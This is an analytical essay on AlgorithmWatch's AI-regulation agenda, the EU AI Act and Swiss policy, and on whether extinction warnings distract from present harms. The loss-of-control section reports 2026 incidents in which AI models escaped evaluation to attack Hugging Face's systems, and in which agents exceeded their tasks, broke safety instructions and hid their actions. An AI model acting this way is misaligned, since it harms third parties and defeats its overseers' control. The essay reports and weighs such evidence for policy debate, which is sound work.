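Müller also fears the power of large technology companies, which rules for individual systems would leave largely intact. In June 2026 she told Heimann that public authorities, schools, media and businesses can hardly avoid the platforms, search engines, AI tools and cloud services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. She said private companies have accumulated great power before, but this combination of economic, public and political power is unique. In her view, these firms both dominate markets and influence what people think. She finds this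 creepy given the openly anti-democratic ideologies coming out of Silicon Valley. On Steiger and Von Gunten's podcast, she added the chipmaker Nvidia to the list and noted that the companies invest in one another.

The word "unique" is debatable, because Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's largest private broadcaster while he governed the country, though he did not also supply the software that other governments ran on. AlgorithmWatch points out that many German federal authorities and nearly all the federal states depend on Microsoft products. A state that cannot easily change its supplier will find it harder to discipline that supplier. Evidence also supports the political side of her argument. Technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry, according to Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*.

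AlgorithmWatch thinks hype makes this dependence worse, because companies sell AI as a solution for everything and customers adopt it without checking the benefits. It has also criticised international organisations on this point. AlgorithmWatch CH's list of *Positions* includes an April 2024 statement entitled *If the UN wants to help humanity, it should not fall for AI hype*.

Müller wants companies to meet conditions before their products reach the market, but her remedies go beyond regulation. She also calls for better civic education, support for journalism, and publicly funded AI. The AI would give a school or a ministry an alternative to the companies' products, though it would have to be good enough for people to choose it.

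### An agenda older than the pause letter

AlgorithmWatch had been asking for most of these rules since August 2021, when it commented on the European Commission's draft of the EU AI Act. Müller presented them to the German parliament two months before the release of ChatGPT. She said anyone using a high-risk system should assess its effects on fundamental rights before and during each new use. Outside auditors should check the assessments, because developers have an interest in selling their products. The public should be able to look up who uses which system and why, and people affected should have a right to an explanation and a right to complain. She also refused to weigh economic benefits against fundamental rights. The 2025 position paper later defended this view with Kant and Nozick.

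The statement does not mention extinction. AlgorithmWatch already had a programme when the warnings came in 2023, and negotiations on the Act were far advanced, which may explain some of its impatience with a debate about a pause. Because the programme predates the warnings, the case for it does not depend on whether they were baseless.

General-purpose AI changed AlgorithmWatch's demands in one respect. In 2022 Müller had complained that the draft Act focused too much on developers and too little on the organisations that use their systems. With large language models, however, the draft asked too little of developers. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* explains that under the Commission's draft, developers escaped several duties if they built a system without a specific use in mind. The expert brief that AlgorithmWatch endorsed in spring 2023 therefore called for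 a broad definition that would cover more than chatbots, and for duties on developers from the first stage of development. It also asked that no developer be able to avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, and that legislators avoid narrow tests that companies could treat as a box-ticking exercise.

A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model cannot inspect the training data, so a disclaimer from the model's provider would leave the firm with duties it cannot fulfil. *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which AlgorithmWatch produced from a workshop in which Müller and Spielkamp took part, proposes shared duties instead. People could assert their rights against any company in the chain and let a non-profit organisation act for them. If harm was plausible, the company would have to prove that it had done what it reasonably could to prevent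 it. By contrast, about 15 industry associations asked legislators in September 2023 not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

### What the EU adopted

AlgorithmWatch got a good part of what it wanted on general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines it broadly, by what a model can do, regardless of how a company markets it. Developers must document such models, inform the businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training material, with some exceptions for open-source models. They cannot disclaim these duties. But a smaller version of the loophole survives. A provider that clearly rules out turning its system into a high-risk one need not give documentation to a customer who does so anyway.

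The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In the preamble, legislators list discrimination and disinformation as possible risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. The same duties therefore address fears of both biased software and extinction. AlgorithmWatch rejected the pause letter, but in spring 2023 it and the letter's organisers both wanted rules for many of the same developers.

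The rules do not serve both camps equally. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out the details, and Bengio, who had signed both 2023 warnings, chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always examine four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), which do not include discrimination. The companies also write their own safety frameworks and decide which risks are acceptable. Oleart and Flores Moleón warn that this makes the companies co-authors of the rules that bind them, which is close to what Müller feared from a voluntary pause.

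The Act did less to meet her older demands. Public bodies, private providers of public services and some lenders and insurers must assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but an ordinary company that screens job applicants need not. Most developers of high-risk systems may still check their own compliance, and national security remains outside the Act. The definition of AI includes the word "autonomy", which Müller had opposed because it might exclude simple programs that do as much harm as complex ones. However, the Act lists targeted job advertisements and decisions about welfare benefits as high-risk uses. In the listed areas, a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, even if a human makes the final decision.

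The EU has postponed these rules. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for AI in employment, education, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It did not roll back any rules that already applied, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, so the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, remain. The amendment also makes it easier to process sensitive data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. This should help auditors, who can hardly test for ethnic discrimination without data on ethnicity. Two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains. Those bans address a present harm, but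 job seekers and welfare recipients will wait another year for the protections closest to AlgorithmWatch's cases.

### The Council of Europe and Switzerland

Switzerland, Müller's own country, is not in the EU, so the Council of Europe AI convention matters more there than EU law. In March 2024, shortly before the convention was adopted, AlgorithmWatch CH demanded "No free ride for tech companies and security authorities!" The adopted text still gives both groups much of the leeway it opposed. The convention fully binds public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose its own measures, and it need not apply the convention to national security at all. The convention would fully cover a Swiss version of Rotterdam's fraud model, but the Swiss parliament would decide how to deal with Facebook's job advertisements.

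Müller thinks the largest gap in Switzerland is also in the private sector, where the law offers very little protection against discrimination. She told Knobel that organisations should be able to sue on behalf of those affected, since individuals often do not know that an algorithm has assessed them. She also wants assessments of how a system will affect people's fundamental rights. In *Which AI do we want?*, Müller and Pannatier also call for measures against the market power of a few companies and for public and non-profit infrastructure.

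The Swiss government plans lighter regulation. It signed the AI convention in March 2025 and wants to change the law mostly sector by sector, with a draft due by the end of 2026, according to BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. Officials point out in the Swiss federal administration's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention* that companies and federal bodies must already assess data processing that poses a high risk to personality or fundamental rights. This duty only partly meets Müller's demand because, as she told the German parliament about EU law, data protection law does not cover every way a system can harm people and was never meant to protect all fundamental rights.

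In early October 2026 the public consultation on the Swiss rules had still not begun, and 30 members of parliament had just formed a group on AI (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026). Müller blames intensive lobbying for the slow pace. According to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026), politicians from every parliamentary group want global AI risks to be the main subject of the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. In November the government rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the motion's aims (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

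## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The people who collected signatures for the extinction statement heard the distraction argument more often than any other objection. Brauner and Chan answered it in TIME in August 2023, arguing that extinction risk and discrimination have common causes, and that setting one against the other makes those causes harder to remove. They did not argue that extinction matters more than discrimination.

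One cause is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Brauner and Chan mention a program meant to direct medical care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by the cost of earlier treatment, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the program discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, seeking efficiency, used AI risk profiles to look for fraud, and its false accusations pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

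Brauner and Chan's extinction scenario extends both causes to much stronger systems. Competition pushes companies to replace expensive workers with AI and to give it more autonomy, until it controls much of the economy, management and the military. If its goals then conflict with ours, people may be unable to take back control. Hinton expected AI to broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years. Brauner and Chan point out that governments regularly plan that far ahead for climate change while also dealing with air pollution and floods.

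The common causes are real, but they explain only part of each problem. A hospital can change its program once somebody notices that it measures the wrong thing, whereas in the extinction scenario the system resists being changed. A welfare recipient's right to a hearing would not restrain a runaway AI agent. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Their proposals for independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions are close to what Müller asks for. But their proposal that governments monitor large amounts of computing power would hardly help the people whom Rotterdam's small fraud model marked as suspects.

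*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports the link that Loi, Müller and Spielkamp draw between present harms and existential risk. It describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate how much they matter.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Extinction warnings might change what the public worries about, what the media cover, where money goes or what lawmakers do. They could affect one of these without affecting the others.

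The best evidence concerns public worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Two took place in the United States, and the third drew half its participants from Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject matter but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

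Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than existential ones whichever items they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which pointed towards distraction. But this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The article's title therefore slightly overstates its finding, which is that no consistent distraction appeared.

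Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. And participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

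Experts do not seem fixated on a single danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, Müller's chief fear, with 23.5%. Disinformation was third. The short period favours near-term harms, so the survey cannot show what the same experts fear in the longer term.

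Evidence on the media is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. But Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" became more frequent after the warnings of spring 2023. Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, so the warnings may not have caused the increase and might even have slowed it. Searches also measure what readers look for, which may differ from what the media cover. Still, the increase is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which talk of extinction makes people forget about bias.

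Loi, Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They take the figure from a 2023 overview on LessWrong and do not say how many years it covers. More importantly, they give no figure for work on present harms, so readers can't tell whether funding for safety research reduced funding for that work. Some grants suggest that it didn't. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for DAIR, Gebru's institute. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over what period.

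These organisations might have received even more without the warnings. But the warnings crowd out funding only if the same money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms, which is doubtful for Open Philanthropy. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and a donor of that kind who lost interest in extinction would probably fund malaria prevention before work on algorithmic discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's argument is stronger for public money. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp mention Britain's Alignment Project, which several governments support, and a research ministry with a fixed AI budget may well have to choose between such projects and work on present harms.

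Their evidence from hiring is weaker. They say research on existential risk takes up a substantial portion of alignment funding, but the footnote describes a "qualitative inspection" of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, collected in late August 2025. Job advertisements show whom a company still wants to hire, not how it spends its money. And not all alignment research is about extinction, since a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions may also stop it from manipulating a lonely user.

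Lawmakers' time is the hardest to measure and probably matters most to AlgorithmWatch. In their sceptical review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that spending resources on one future "inevitably" redirects them from another future or a present problem. That would be true if lawmakers had a fixed amount of time for AI, but frightening warnings can also lead a parliament to spend more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued after both warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

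Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point to influence behind the scenes. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They are right to worry about this access, but they name no protection that Heinrich dropped or neglected as a result. The influence they describe also began before the public warnings, so it is weak evidence of what those warnings did.

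As a further example, Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, which shows that it reached the top of European politics. They also say, more oddly, that ties between Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen wants to speed AI up, so his influence is at least as likely to have worked against the people who issued the warnings.

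The clearest sign that extinction warnings crowd out discussion of present harms comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and equality together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. An agenda has limited room, so AlgorithmWatch could reasonably raise the same objection if global risks dominate the Geneva summit in 2027. The evidence from legislation supports the argument less, since nothing shows that fear of extinction caused the EU to delay its rules for hiring and welfare systems.

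### How remote is loss of control?

Whether attention to extinction is a distraction also depends on how large the danger is. A day that a minister spends on the possibility of AI escaping human control is wasted if that cannot happen, but well spent if there is a real chance that it will happen soon, even though other work has to wait. The argument therefore depends heavily on Spielkamp's 2023 description of the risks as extremely unrealistic.

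At that time one could still defend it by saying that AI strong enough to threaten humanity was far off, but this defence has become very weak. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the group member with the shortest forecast had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

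Their most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to internal data for the assessment. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers. That may be its real reason, but the public still has to trust a result without seeing how it was reached, much like the people scored by Rotterdam's program.

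Forecasts like these also move a lot. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting. However, recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that experts and the general public both expected too little progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

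Whether such a system would escape control is a separate question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. The report finds that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level required, and that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also called current abilities insufficient, but it relied on the February report for this and so adds little independent support.

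Events in the summer of 2026 made the tendency harder to dismiss. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack while the company was evaluating them (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests in real time.

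The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly and co-chaired by Bengio, examined the Hugging Face breach. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

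Humans stopped the July incident. An agent that threatened humanity would have to keep running despite attempts to shut it down, gain enough resources to defeat its opponents, and cause harm on an enormous scale. No incident so far has come near that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, although it thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines a model's motives, capabilities and skill at evading monitoring into one score. The tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, below a substantial level, but some were about a year old.

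Low scores on AI risk evaluations are reassuring only if the tests are good. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available evaluations and finds weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, which it attributes to immature testing rather than low risk. This is a fair reading, but a poor test can also make a harmless model look dangerous.

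Bareis and colleagues still doubt that such scenarios deserve priority. They analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many assume machines will become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how. Others give dates and probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. These are serious faults, and the last also matters for AlgorithmWatch, because governments could use those dependencies to slow AI development.

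The danger can be real even though the papers are flawed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be conscious to do it. In one of the reviewed papers, Thorstad argues that hardware limits and falling research productivity undermine predictions of runaway growth. He may be right in the long run, but METR's estimate is evidence against a slowdown now. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so they could not consider the evidence from 2026.

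Spielkamp's phrase no longer fits what is known. Mowshowitz calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity loses control over the future during 2027, and he says Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Neither can cite similar past cases. But systems that can do much of the work are close, some have already acted against their operators' intentions, and the people who test them cannot rule out worse. A government has good reason to prepare for that even if it thinks the earliest predicted dates are wrong.

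### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermist ethics suits AI companies because it concentrates on risks that don't threaten their profits. Profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control, and they no longer matter if it escapes and wipes out humanity. Meanwhile, a company can present its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid answering for the harm it does now.

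The argument leaves out the outcomes between perfect control and extinction. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped its operators for a few days and damaged another company's systems. After an incident like that, people can still sue, cancel contracts or demand new laws. Preventing extinction would also cost companies money long before anyone knew whether the danger was real, because a mandatory test can delay a product and a pause would delay all of them. Brauner and Chan want companies to spend less on making AI smarter, and the industry is unlikely to pay anyone to campaign for that.

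According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence extinction warning, also helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. By contrast, the trade associations had lobbied the EU against strict rules for general-purpose AI. If the warnings served only to protect the industry, the people behind them would be unlikely to help write such a bill.

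A large share of the extinction statement's signatories are academics, which makes a coordinated company ploy unlikely, but companies may still have benefited. A professor's sincere warning may help a chief executive convince investors that the company's product is immensely powerful. Bareis and colleagues suspect companies of using talk of AGI in this way to raise their value. Large companies may also welcome tests that smaller rivals cannot afford.

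So the accusation is more convincing against company heads than against the warnings in general. An executive could enjoy a reputation for concern while letting a trade association oppose the law that would put that concern into practice. AlgorithmWatch has good reason to judge executives by the laws they support. Many of the people it suspects would pass the same test, because they have asked for audits, liability and limits on development that the companies would have to pay for.
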